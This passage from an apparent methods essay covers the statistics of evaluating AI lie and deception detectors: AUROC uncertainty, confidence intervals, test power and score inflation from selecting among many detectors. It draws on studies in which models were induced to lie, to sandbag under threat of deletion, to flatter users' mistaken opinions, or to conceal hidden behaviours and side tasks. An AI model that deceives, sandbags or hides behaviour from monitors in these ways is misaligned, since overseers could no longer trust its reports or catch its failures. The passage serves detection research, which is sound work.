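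Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a classification task with 90 examples and 1,000 features, a ratio that a probe on a small dataset could easily have. Confidence intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. To reach the intended 10%, they would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) separate an example's effect on the result through its own test score from its effect through the detectors it helps to train. Standard formulas for the uncertainty of an AUROC, such as DeLong's, cover only the first effect. Using more folds doesn't fix this, because the main part of the variance is the same for any number of folds. More folds can also add noise to an AUROC, because ordinary cross-validation compares positives and negatives only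 within the same fold, and smaller folds contain fewer such pairs.

Bates and colleagues proved that, for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many different samples, rather than the error of the particular model just fitted. This is a drawback for a company about to deploy one detector, but it is arguably what researchers want when estimating a ceiling, because a ceiling is a claim about a method.

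Most of these difficulties disappear with enough data. Wu and Wei, for example, could set aside 36,000 test examples per dataset and still train on a million.

### What low and high ceilings can show

If the three premises hold, a low ceiling counts against a method, but only against the kinds of detector that researchers tried. Even among known kinds, the best choice can depend on the amount of data. For one 32-billion-parameter model, Wu and Wei found that a simple probe reading a single token was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and a more complex probe reading every token was better with more. A team with 5,000 labels would have chosen the simple probe and underestimated what probes could do.

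Hollinsworth and colleagues overturned a low score more directly. They tested their probes on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to deny a hidden behaviour, on which earlier probes had done poorly. The new probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on four of the seven, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. More varied training data and a more complex probe may explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since a much simpler measure, how readily the model would admit to an untruthful answer, did about as well on average. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two groups used different performance measures and may not have kept the same replies, but the earlier result was clearly not a ceiling for all detectors.

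A high ceiling supports only the conclusion that something in the dataset distinguishes the positives from the negatives. This might be the property of interest or something that happens to accompany it. If the lies in a dataset are all longer than the honest replies, a probe could score 0.99 by measuring length. Wu and Wei found that on many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label, which helps explain why probes do so well on them with so few examples. In their own datasets, each example has a partner with the opposite label, and the two differ only in the words that determine the label. This makes accidental clues less likely, and the scores are lower. Most of the in-distribution references of Natarajan and colleagues are nearly perfect, which shows that probes can detect those lies given labelled examples of each kind, but not that a single detector could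 find all of them.

### Fine-tuned lie detectors at Anthropic

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, reported both a high score and a low one. Hopkins and colleagues wanted to know why lie detectors do badly on new kinds of lies. One possibility was that researchers had trained them on lies the model had not produced itself, so Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open-weight models, using 12 settings designed to make the models lie.

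In some settings, a model answered a factual question under neutral conditions and then again under pressure, for example while playing the publicist of a family with a scandal to hide. In another, a chess-playing model was told it would be deleted if it played too well, to see whether it would deliberately choose bad moves (sandbagging). Other settings tested whether models would agree with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy), or would make up a justification for an answer they had picked because a star marked it. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies with access to the full facts and changed about 25% of the labels.

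Hopkins and colleagues chose to train Gemma-3, a family of Google models, because it had room to improve. When they asked the 27-billion-parameter version about its own lies, its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. They then fine-tuned Gemma models to read a transcript followed by a question such as "Did you lie?" and answer A for yes or B for no. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each run made up to five passes through about 5,000 examples, half of them lies, and could end early if performance on validation data stopped improving.

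Training used half of the lie types, and testing covered all of them. On the types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. Neither further passes through the data nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

The detectors did best on new lies that resembled the ones they were trained on. Training on one kind of sycophancy helped with other kinds, and training on models that falsely denied being able to make text drawings helped with the chess setting, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the detectors had probably learned the surface form of each setting, and suggested that some of the examples may not have been lies in the full sense. A model that picks a starred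 answer may not know why it did so, and a model playing a publicist may not hold its usual beliefs while in character.

Larger models often did better with no training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. The comparison with Gemma isn't exact, because each model seems to have judged its own lies. A language model also decided the labels, so Qwen's score may partly reflect agreement with that model.

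Neither of the two main scores is a ceiling on lie detection. The 0.95 shows that a fine-tuned Gemma model can recognise familiar kinds of lies, possibly by their surface form. The 0.70 to 0.75 measures how well that ability transfers to kinds of lies absent from the training data. More examples of the familiar kinds would probably not have raised this lower score much, because the gains stopped early. The argument for using all the data requires training data from the target distribution, and the detectors had none, so it doesn't apply here.

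The lower score is still more useful to an operator who plans to use this method and expects unfamiliar lies. Hopkins and colleagues limit their negative result to supervised fine-tuning on model outputs, and note that they did not try training all of a model's weights or using its internal representations. Two months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that probes on internal representations detected agents' hidden side tasks with an AUROC of up to 0.987, although these tasks were very different from the probes' training data. Their models were also much larger than Gemma-3, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the type of detector.

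## How the number of test examples sets the uncertainty of a score

Researchers deciding how much data to hold back for testing need to know how much precision each test example adds to a score. The formulas in this section assume that test examples are independent. Examples that share a template or a source provide less information, so the formulas need a further correction for them.

A true positive rate is a proportion, and so are a false positive rate and an accuracy. The standard error of a proportion is

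SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the rate and n is the number of examples that count towards it. If a detector catches 80 of 100 lies, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 72% to 88%. With 400 lies the standard error would be 2 points, and with 1,600 it would be 1 point. Halving the uncertainty always takes four times as many examples.

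Only lies count towards n here. Balanced accuracy also uses the honest replies, but the smaller group still limits its precision. Suppose the same detector correctly leaves 90% of 1,000 honest replies unflagged, a rate with a standard error of 0.9 points. The standard error of balanced accuracy is then half of √(4² + 0.9²), or about 2.1 points, almost all of it from the 100 lies.

### The standard error of AUROC

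AUROC is a proportion of pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. A test with 27 lies and 27 honest replies has 729 pairs, and each reply appears in 27 of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula that allows for this. For an AUROC of A, measured on P positives and N negatives, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N).

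Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Both depend on the score distributions. Hanley and McNeil suggested the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact for one family of distributions. They found that other plausible distributions gave similar or slightly smaller standard errors.

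For an AUROC of 0.95, Q₁ is 0.9048, Q₂ is 0.9256 and A² is 0.9025. With 27 examples per class, the numerator is 0.0475 + 26 × 0.0023 + 26 × 0.0231, or about 0.708. Dividing by 27² (729) and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.031. The table shows the same calculation for larger test sets.

| Examples per class | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.031 | 0.889 to 1.011 |
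| 270 | 0.010 | 0.931 to 0.969 |
| 2,700 | 0.003 | 0.944 to 0.956 |

Each tenfold increase in test examples narrows the interval by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The smallest test is the size of AI Liar, the 54-example dataset of Natarajan and colleagues, if half of that dataset's examples are lies. The interval for this test extends above 1, the maximum possible AUROC.

Hanley and McNeil warned that a symmetric interval is wrong when the AUROC is near 1, because the measured value can fall far below the true value but can't rise far above it. They judged whether a test was large enough by converting it into an equivalent number of independent pairs and checking that the detector would misrank at least five of them. By that method, 27 examples per class are equivalent to about 49 independent pairs, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would misrank only two or three. With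 270 examples per class, it would misrank about 25, so the symmetric interval is fine.

When one class is much smaller than the other, the smaller class accounts for most of the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues' deception probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with false reports and 295 without. The formula gives a standard error of 0.017. Ten times as many runs with false reports would reduce it to 0.005, but ten times as many runs without them would leave it at 0.017.

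The formula exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because under its approximations for Q₁ and Q₂, most of the uncertainty comes from the positives. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the two classes matter equally. But even then, with 27 examples of each class and an AUROC of 0.95, adding unlimited examples of one class would reduce the standard error by less than a third.

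### What DeLong's method adds

DeLong's method, published in 1988, estimates the uncertainty from the actual scores instead of assuming a distribution. For each positive, it calculates the share of negatives that score lower. For each negative, it calculates the share of positives that score higher. The squared standard error is the variance of the positives' shares divided by the number of positives, plus the variance of the negatives' shares divided by the number of negatives.

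For example, in the first section's table of ten replies, lie A outscores all six honest replies, and the other three lies each outscore five of the six. The variance of these four shares is 0.0069. Only A outscores honest reply B, but all four lies outscore each of the other five honest replies, and the variance of these six shares is 0.094. The squared standard error is 0.0069/4 + 0.094/6 = 0.017, so the standard error is 0.13. About 90% of the squared error comes from the honest replies, because B's score is so different from the others. Hanley and McNeil's approximation also gives 0.13, but it attributes most of the uncertainty to the lies, since it uses only the AUROC and the size of each class.

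The two methods usually agree in larger tests. Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, simulated 100 combinations of test size and score distribution, 5,000 times each. DeLong's method, Hanley and McNeil's, and an older one by Bamber gave nearly the same results when scores were continuous and each class had more than about 30 examples. In smaller tests, all three tended to understate the uncertainty when the detector separated the classes well.

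Cleves also simulated scores with only four, six or eight possible values. For these scores, Hanley and McNeil's method gave larger standard errors than the other two methods, and often larger than the true ones. A language model that rates the suspiciousness of a reply from 1 to 5 produces similar scores, so DeLong's method is the better choice for it.

### Intervals for small tests

The normal interval for a proportion fails most obviously when a detector catches every case. At a 5% false positive rate, Zhang and colleagues' probe caught all 37 false reports. The formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/37) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a detector that catches 95% of such reports in the long run would catch all 37 about 15% of the time.

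The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error at each possible true rate instead of at the measured one. It contains every true rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate. For a measured rate p and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval for a score of 37 out of 37 runs from 90.6% to 100%. The probe caught 18.9% at a 1% false positive rate, and the interval for that score runs from 9.5% to 34.2%.

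The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. It contains every rate that an exact test at the 5% level would not reject. For a score of 37 out of 37, it runs from 90.5% to 100%. Over repeated tests, it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time and often more, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argued that researchers should stop using the normal interval for small tests. The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 tests of each accuracy with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions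 they contained it less often.

Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test results many times, also performed poorly. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals that treated every accuracy as equally likely beforehand. Bowyer and colleagues found similar problems when they compared two models and when they calculated F1, which combines the share of positives caught with the share of flagged examples that are truly positive.

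Miller had recommended the normal approximation and called bootstrapping unnecessary in most cases. The disagreement is narrow, because Miller's advice was for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works with thousands. They decline to say how many questions are enough. They argue for the alternatives because these are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests, which seems right.

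The shortfall from 95% to 92.5% is an average over all accuracies. The normal interval is much worse for rates near 0 or 1, which are common for detectors. If a detector's true false positive rate is 1% and a researcher tests it on 100 harmless examples, there is a 37% chance of no false alarms, and the interval is then just 0%. In this example, the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

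Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also ran simulations for tests with fewer than 100 examples and advises against bootstrap intervals. The accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples.

The Wilson formula can also correct the AUROC interval for 27 examples per class, which otherwise runs from 0.889 to 1.011, above the maximum possible AUROC of 1. Treating the examples as 49 independent pairs, following Hanley and McNeil, gives an interval from 0.85 to 0.98.

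### Low false positive rates

Measuring a low false positive rate requires a large test set because false alarms are rare. If a threshold flags 10 of 1,000 harmless examples, the measured rate is 1%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

This calculation assumes that researchers chose the threshold beforehand. If they choose it to flag 1% of the test examples, the measured rate is 1% by design and can't be used to estimate chance error. With 600 human texts per source, as in Perrone and Romano's benchmark, a threshold at the sixth-highest score is likely to have a true rate of false positives between about 0.4% and 1.9%. The detection rate "at 1%" is therefore the detection rate at some unknown point in that range. This matters a lot for a detector whose detection rate rises steeply there, such as Zhang and colleagues' probe.

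A test with no false alarms can only put an upper limit on the true false-alarm rate. If that rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance equals 5%. For small p, the limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Harmless examples, none flagged | 95% upper limit on the false positive rate |
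|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the 339 harmless prompts in *Confidently Wrong*, its true false positive rate could still be almost 0.9%.

### Comparing two detectors

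Researchers usually want to know whether one detector is better than another. Suppose two detectors have true accuracies of 90% and 92%, and a researcher counts a measured difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the researcher to detect the difference 80% of the time, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because a normally distributed result falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its average only 20% of the time.

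If each detector has its own test set of n examples, the squared standard error of the difference is the sum of the two separate ones:

(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08)/n = 0.1636/n.

Setting the difference of 0.02 equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

n = 2.8² × 0.1636/0.02² ≈ 3,200.

That is 3,200 examples for each detector, or 6,400 in total. Telling 90% from 91% would take about 13,500 each.

Testing both detectors on the same examples is much more efficient. Examples that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to tell the detectors apart. Suppose exactly one of them is right on 6% of examples. For their accuracies to differ by 2 points, the better detector must be the one that is right on 4% of all examples and the worse one on 2%. Give each example a value of 1 if only the better detector is right, −1 if only the worse one is, and 0 otherwise. The average value is 0.02, and the variance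 is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596. The required number of examples is

n = 2.8² × 0.0596/0.02² ≈ 1,170,

and both detectors use the same 1,170. The researcher would expect about 47 examples that only the better detector got right and 23 that only the worse one did. McNemar's test, the standard test for this design, compares these two counts.

The saving depends on how often the detectors disagree. All the rows below are for accuracies of 90% and 92%.

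| Examples on which exactly one detector is right | Shared examples needed |
|---|---|
| 16.4% (unrelated errors) | 3,210 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 6% | 1,170 |
| 2% (the lowest possible) | 385 |

Models tend to fail on the same questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that frontier models' question scores on popular tests had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured the effect on sample size in 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it. At the typical rate of disagreement, a paired design needed about a quarter as many questions as an unpaired one. The benefit may be smaller for two detectors of different types, such as a probe and a language model that reads transcripts, because their mistakes are probably less similar.

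Singh's results also show that a test's difficulty is a poor predictor of how many questions a paired comparison needs. A typical comparison required 2,164 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to show that two models were within 2 points of each other, but only 749 from GPQA, a harder science test. GPQA required fewer because the compressed models disagreed with the originals less often on it.

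A test that finds no significant difference between two detectors doesn't show that they are equally good, since it may have been too small to detect a difference. A company that wants to replace a monitor with a cheaper version has to state the largest loss in performance it would accept, then test whether the true loss is smaller. In one of Singh's examples, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems. But they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems, so establishing that they were within 2 points of each other would have taken at least 2,730 problems.

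Some detectors, such as language models that reason before answering, also give different answers to the same example on different runs. Averaging several answers per example reduces this noise, but it can't remove the uncertainty due to the choice of examples. In a worked example by Miller with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

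For AUROC, Hanley and McNeil tabulated the sample sizes needed to compare two detectors tested on separate examples. Distinguishing an AUROC of 0.95 from 0.975 with 80% power takes 457 positives and 457 negatives for each detector. This assumes a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and so needs fewer examples than a two-sided test. Their follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), covers detectors tested on the same examples, where the correlation between the two AUROCs reduces the standard error of the difference. DeLong's method estimates this correlation directly from the scores.

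### Power in eight safety test suites

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied these calculations to eight collections of prompts for testing the safety of language models. The study concerns how often models produce harmful output, not how well detectors work, but the same arithmetic applies because both are proportions.

Kaur supposed that one model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and an improved one to 0.5%. For each suite, the study simulated 8,000 comparisons between two such models to see how often a test would detect the improvement.

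| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight benchmarks reached the usual target of 80% power; XSTest had the lowest power and SafetyBench the highest. Reaching 80% would take about 3,680 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or about 4,670 with a two-sided one.

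The figures depend on the assumed harm rate, which Kaur took from sparse published estimates. With a rate of 8% instead of 1%, half of the suites had enough power. The simulation also distinguished the suites only by their number of prompts, although they measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The results describe what tests of these sizes can detect and don't measure how good the suites are.

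Kaur also treated the two models' results as independent, although developers could run both on the same prompts. Testing two detectors on the same examples can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new detector has halved a 1% false positive rate. With separate examples, this takes the same 3,680 per detector. If both detectors run on the same examples, and the new one raises no false alarms that the old one didn't, about 1,350 are enough.

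A test too small to compare two models can still give useful information about one. If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench's 520 prompts, its true harm rate on such prompts is probably below 0.57%. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. Someone who initially thought harm rates of 1% and 0.5% were equally likely should consider 0.5% about 14 times as likely as 1% after 520 clean results.

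The same result provides little evidence about rarer harms. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.05% would be only 1.3 times as likely to pass them all.

Developers of detectors for rare but serious events face the same problem. A monitor that misses one in a thousand attacks will probably catch every attack in a test set of 500.

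### Reporting practice since 2024

The formulas are decades old, but the way researchers now apply them to language models largely comes from Miller, who recommended reporting a standard error and the number of questions with every score, comparing models question by question, and checking a test's power before running it. In Miller's main worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller concluded that new tests should have at least 1,000. The assumptions behind the 969 figure correspond to two detectors that disagree on about 11% of test examples.

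Software now makes most of these calculations easy. *evalci* calculates Wilson and exact intervals, McNemar's test and sample sizes from a table of per-question results. Its author used it to reanalyse the MMLU scores of nine models, each tested on about 14,000 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for 36 comparisons. Only the overall scores were public, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered separate questions. A paired test might have found some of these gaps significant.

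Surveys suggest that many researchers still leave out such statistics, although the best-known figure is from before Miller's paper could have had much effect. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is better read as a baseline, though later writers often quote it as a description of the field today.

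More recent evidence is patchy. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of a small and very new literature, found that 12 of 27 papers testing a model gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. This is better than the 16% in the earlier survey, but the two samples are too different to show a trend. In a neighbouring field, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that the share of papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. However, a standard deviation in such papers usually describes variation between training runs, not uncertainty from the choice of test examples. None of these surveys looked specifically at detectors.

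Published error bars can also be hard to interpret. Arawjo notes in a blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), that the error bars AI companies show mostly extend one standard error either way, often without a label. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. The only exception Arawjo had found was METR, an independent AI testing organisation, which showed labelled 95% intervals.

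According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals. A conference checklist reprinted in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) tells authors to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values.

Readers could work out many missing intervals if papers published the underlying counts. But Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful responses and trials. A paired comparison requires the result for every example. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with the individual test results behind it, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

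## How choosing the best of many detectors raises the reported score

The standard errors above assume that researchers picked the detector before they saw its test score. If they test several detectors and report the highest score, that score will be too high on average, because a detector is more likely to score highest when chance raised its score. Selection inflation is the amount by which the winning score exceeds the winner's true performance.

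Choosing the better of just two detectors is enough to raise the reported score. Suppose both have a true AUROC of 0.80 and each measured score has a standard error of 0.03. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. Over many test sets, the average comes out at 0.80, but the gap is never negative, so the higher score comes out above 0.80. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, half the gap averages 0.56 standard errors, or 0.017.

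The table extends this to more detectors, all equally good and with independent errors.

| Detectors compared | Expected excess in standard errors | Expected excess if the standard error is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.097 |

The best of 16 such detectors would score about 0.853 on average, even though each has a true AUROC of 0.80. The excess grows slowly as more detectors are compared, and comparing 1,000 inflates the best score by less than twice as much as comparing 16.

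The excess is proportional to the standard error, so it shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. Four times as many examples would cut the excess for 16 detectors from 0.053 to 0.026.

The expected excess is also smaller when the detectors' errors are correlated, as they usually are when every detector runs on the same examples. An unusually easy set of lies raises all the scores and gives no detector an advantage. If the correlation between any two detectors' errors is r, the expected excess is √(1 − r) times as large, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The shared error still affects the winning score, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

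Real differences between detectors reduce the excess further. Suppose the true AUROCs of the 16 detectors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.06, twice the standard error. The winner's measured score would be about 0.12 above the group's true average, with roughly 0.095 of that due to real superiority and 0.024 due to luck. With four times as many test examples, the part due to luck would fall to about 0.006, whereas the square-root rule would only halve it.

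### Matching probes to kinds of deception

The post-hoc best of 0.797 that Natarajan and colleagues called a ceiling came from a search of this type, over the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions used to train the probes.

They concentrated on the wording because it affected the scores most. They first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, varying the instructions, the facts, the tokens the probe reads and the layer of the model. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other three factors explained more than 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

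Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote new instruction pairs. Sixteen target types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, such as bluff, evasion, concealment and white lies. Another 34 reword the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven are controls for harmless behaviour such as joking. Natarajan and colleagues tested the Gemma probes on ten datasets, each containing 54 to 1,136 replies.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
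|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen on the test results | 0.797 |

They concluded that no single probe will catch every kind of deception, and that organisations should decide which kinds worry them and use probes matched to those. Much of the evidence for this is the gap of 0.076 between the last two rows.

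Luck could account for part of that gap. For an AUROC of 0.7, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of 0.03 to 0.07 on nine of the ten datasets. The estimate for the largest dataset is one of the least precise, because only 22 of its replies are deceptive, according to the paper. If the 16 probes were equally good and had independent errors, picking the best one for each dataset would raise the mean AUROC by about 0.07, nearly the whole gap.

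Those assumptions are too pessimistic. Many of the probes are nearly interchangeable, with an average correlation of about 0.85 among the scores of six of them. Some probes are also truly better than others on a given dataset. The real inflation is therefore probably a few hundredths at most, but it could still be a substantial share of 0.076.

The validation choice has a weakness in the other direction. With only 150 replies from three datasets, it may have missed a probe with a better average over all ten. The true gap between one good general probe and a set of matched ones could be smaller for that reason too. (One of the three, AI Liar, would have only four of its 54 replies left for testing.)

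Natarajan and colleagues also report that on every dataset, at least one deception-type probe beat the standard probe. This is weak evidence by itself. If all 17 probes were equally good, at least one of the 16 deception-type probes would beat the standard probe on a given dataset 94% of the time, and this would happen on all ten datasets about 55% of the time.

### Is a mean AUROC of 0.797 achievable?

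Natarajan and colleagues argue that an operator who knows the type of deception in advance could reach this ceiling. The largest gain seems to support them. On a dataset in which models are pressured to contradict facts they know, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 and the best matched probe, trained on instructions about giving convenient answers, had 0.697. The difference of 0.323 is about nine times the standard error of either score, so it can't be explained by luck.

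But the standard probe's AUROC of 0.374 is well below chance. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, and the matched probe beats that by only 0.071, or about two standard errors. An operator without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse the scores, so the matched probe does have a practical advantage. Still, the gain is large more because the standard probe failed badly than because the matched probe worked well. This dataset alone accounts for 0.032 of the post-hoc best's average lead of 0.108 over the standard probe.

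A more direct check is to pick the best probe on one half of a dataset and see where it ranks on the other half. Natarajan and colleagues did this with 16 probes, splitting each dataset ten times. The chosen probe ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases (6.25% by chance) and in the top three in 67% (19% by chance). On one dataset of instructed lies, the same probe came first every time. On another, where every probe did fairly poorly, the probes' rankings on the two halves were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.20.

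So the choice is clearly not random. The ranks may even understate its value, because a fall from first to second means almost no loss in AUROC when the two probes are near copies. However, Natarajan and colleagues reported only ranks for this test. From the same runs, they could have computed the chosen probes' mean AUROC on the unused halves, which would have shown directly how much of the 0.797 remains.

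Even a good result there would have limited practical value, because an operator with half of a dataset labelled could train a probe on those labels instead. Judging by the in-distribution references, that probe's AUROC would usually be above 0.99. Choosing among ready-made probes is most useful to someone who has few or no labels and knows only what kind of deception to expect.

Natarajan and colleagues tested that case with synthetic data. For each of the 16 types of deception, they prompted the model either to deceive in that way or to refrain, using different wording from the training instructions. The matched probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 sets, which would happen by luck about 4% of the time if each comparison were a coin flip. It ranked in the top three on eight sets, compared with three expected by chance. Its AUROC reached 0.999 for evasion and 0.993 for hoaxes, but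 many other probes also did well on those sets, and Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes probably share a general signal of deceptive intent.

This is decent evidence that matching helps, but it doesn't establish the 0.797 figure, because the synthetic sets follow the same taxonomy as the probes, while real datasets mix types or fit none of them well. A fairer test would assign each of the ten datasets a type from its description, before anyone sees the scores, and then average the AUROCs of the assigned probes. On the same data, that average could not exceed 0.797 and would probably be lower.

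### A month of repeated selection

In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection competition with a $50,000 prize pool, competing teams repeatedly chose between detectors. The detectors had to score replies from language models that had lied for various reasons. Nine independent teams produced the datasets, and the final ranking used the mean AUROC over test datasets that no competitor had seen.

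The most detailed account comes from EleutherAI (2026), a research group that led the competition for most of July. The competition used three families of models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions fine-tuned to lie in particular styles. Black-box detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller, trusted model. White-box detectors could also read the suspect model's activations.

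During the competition, a public leaderboard showed each entry's score on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. Each dataset had 400 replies per model family. Each team could submit a new detector every 30 minutes. The ranking used balanced accuracy for three weeks and then AUROC.

Iris was nearly useless for choosing between good entries. One of the organisers' baselines, a language model that judged the transcripts, already had a mean AUROC of 0.961 on Iris, but only 0.53 to 0.61 on Notus. By the second week, EleutherAI had an entry that scored 0.985 on Iris and 0.871 on Notus. Its best final entry scored 0.987 and 0.903, so almost all the later progress was on Notus.

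With 200 lies and 200 honest replies, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.011. If two entries run on the same replies and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the difference between their AUROCs still has a standard error of 0.008, so a gap of a few thousandths on one dataset is within sampling error. The leaderboard's mean over all six combinations of dataset and model family was more precise, with a standard error of roughly 0.005 for the leading entries.

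Two EleutherAI researchers, with coding agents doing much of the work, produced around 290 detector modules in the month. If 290 equally good and unrelated detectors had competed on one set of 400 replies, the top score would have been about 0.03 too high. The actual inflation on the leaderboard was surely much lower, because the modules shared many parts and differed in quality, and EleutherAI submitted only some of them, mostly to test hypotheses it had written down beforehand.

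In the method this search produced, the trusted model answered the user's question itself and rewrote the suspect's reply as a list of plain claims. It then judged twice whether the reply was deceptive, with the answer options reversed the second time. EleutherAI finished with a mean AUROC of 0.926 in the black-box track. Adding the suspect's judgement of its own transcript, and in some cases a probe, gave 0.945 in the white-box track.

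On the last day, after a rapid series of small improvements, the team SAIN overtook it with about 0.95 and 0.97. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the white-box lead of roughly 0.025. A team submitting every half hour for four weeks could have made about 1,300 attempts, and the best score among 1,300 equally good, unrelated entries would be only about 0.017 too high. But many of the small improvements would have been too small to distinguish from noise.

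The hidden test gave much lower scores. It had ten datasets of 154 to 400 replies, and the organisers published 30 entries. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared the entries on eight of the datasets, and the top entry's mean AUROC on those eight was 0.868.

Selection inflation probably explains little of the fall from 0.97, because the hidden datasets contained different and sometimes harder lies. On one, named after the bluffing game Blood on the Clocktower, no white-box entry scored above 0.610. The top entry's score is also the highest of 30, but selection inflates it little, because the entries' scores differed by far more than the standard error of a mean over these datasets, which is about 0.012.

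Picking the best white-box entry separately for each of the eight datasets gives a mean of 0.901, which is 0.033 higher than the top single entry's mean. Natarajan and colleagues' 0.797 was calculated the same way. Like that figure, 0.901 reflects both real specialisation and luck, especially on three datasets with only 26 to 34 lies each.

### Choosing without inflating the score

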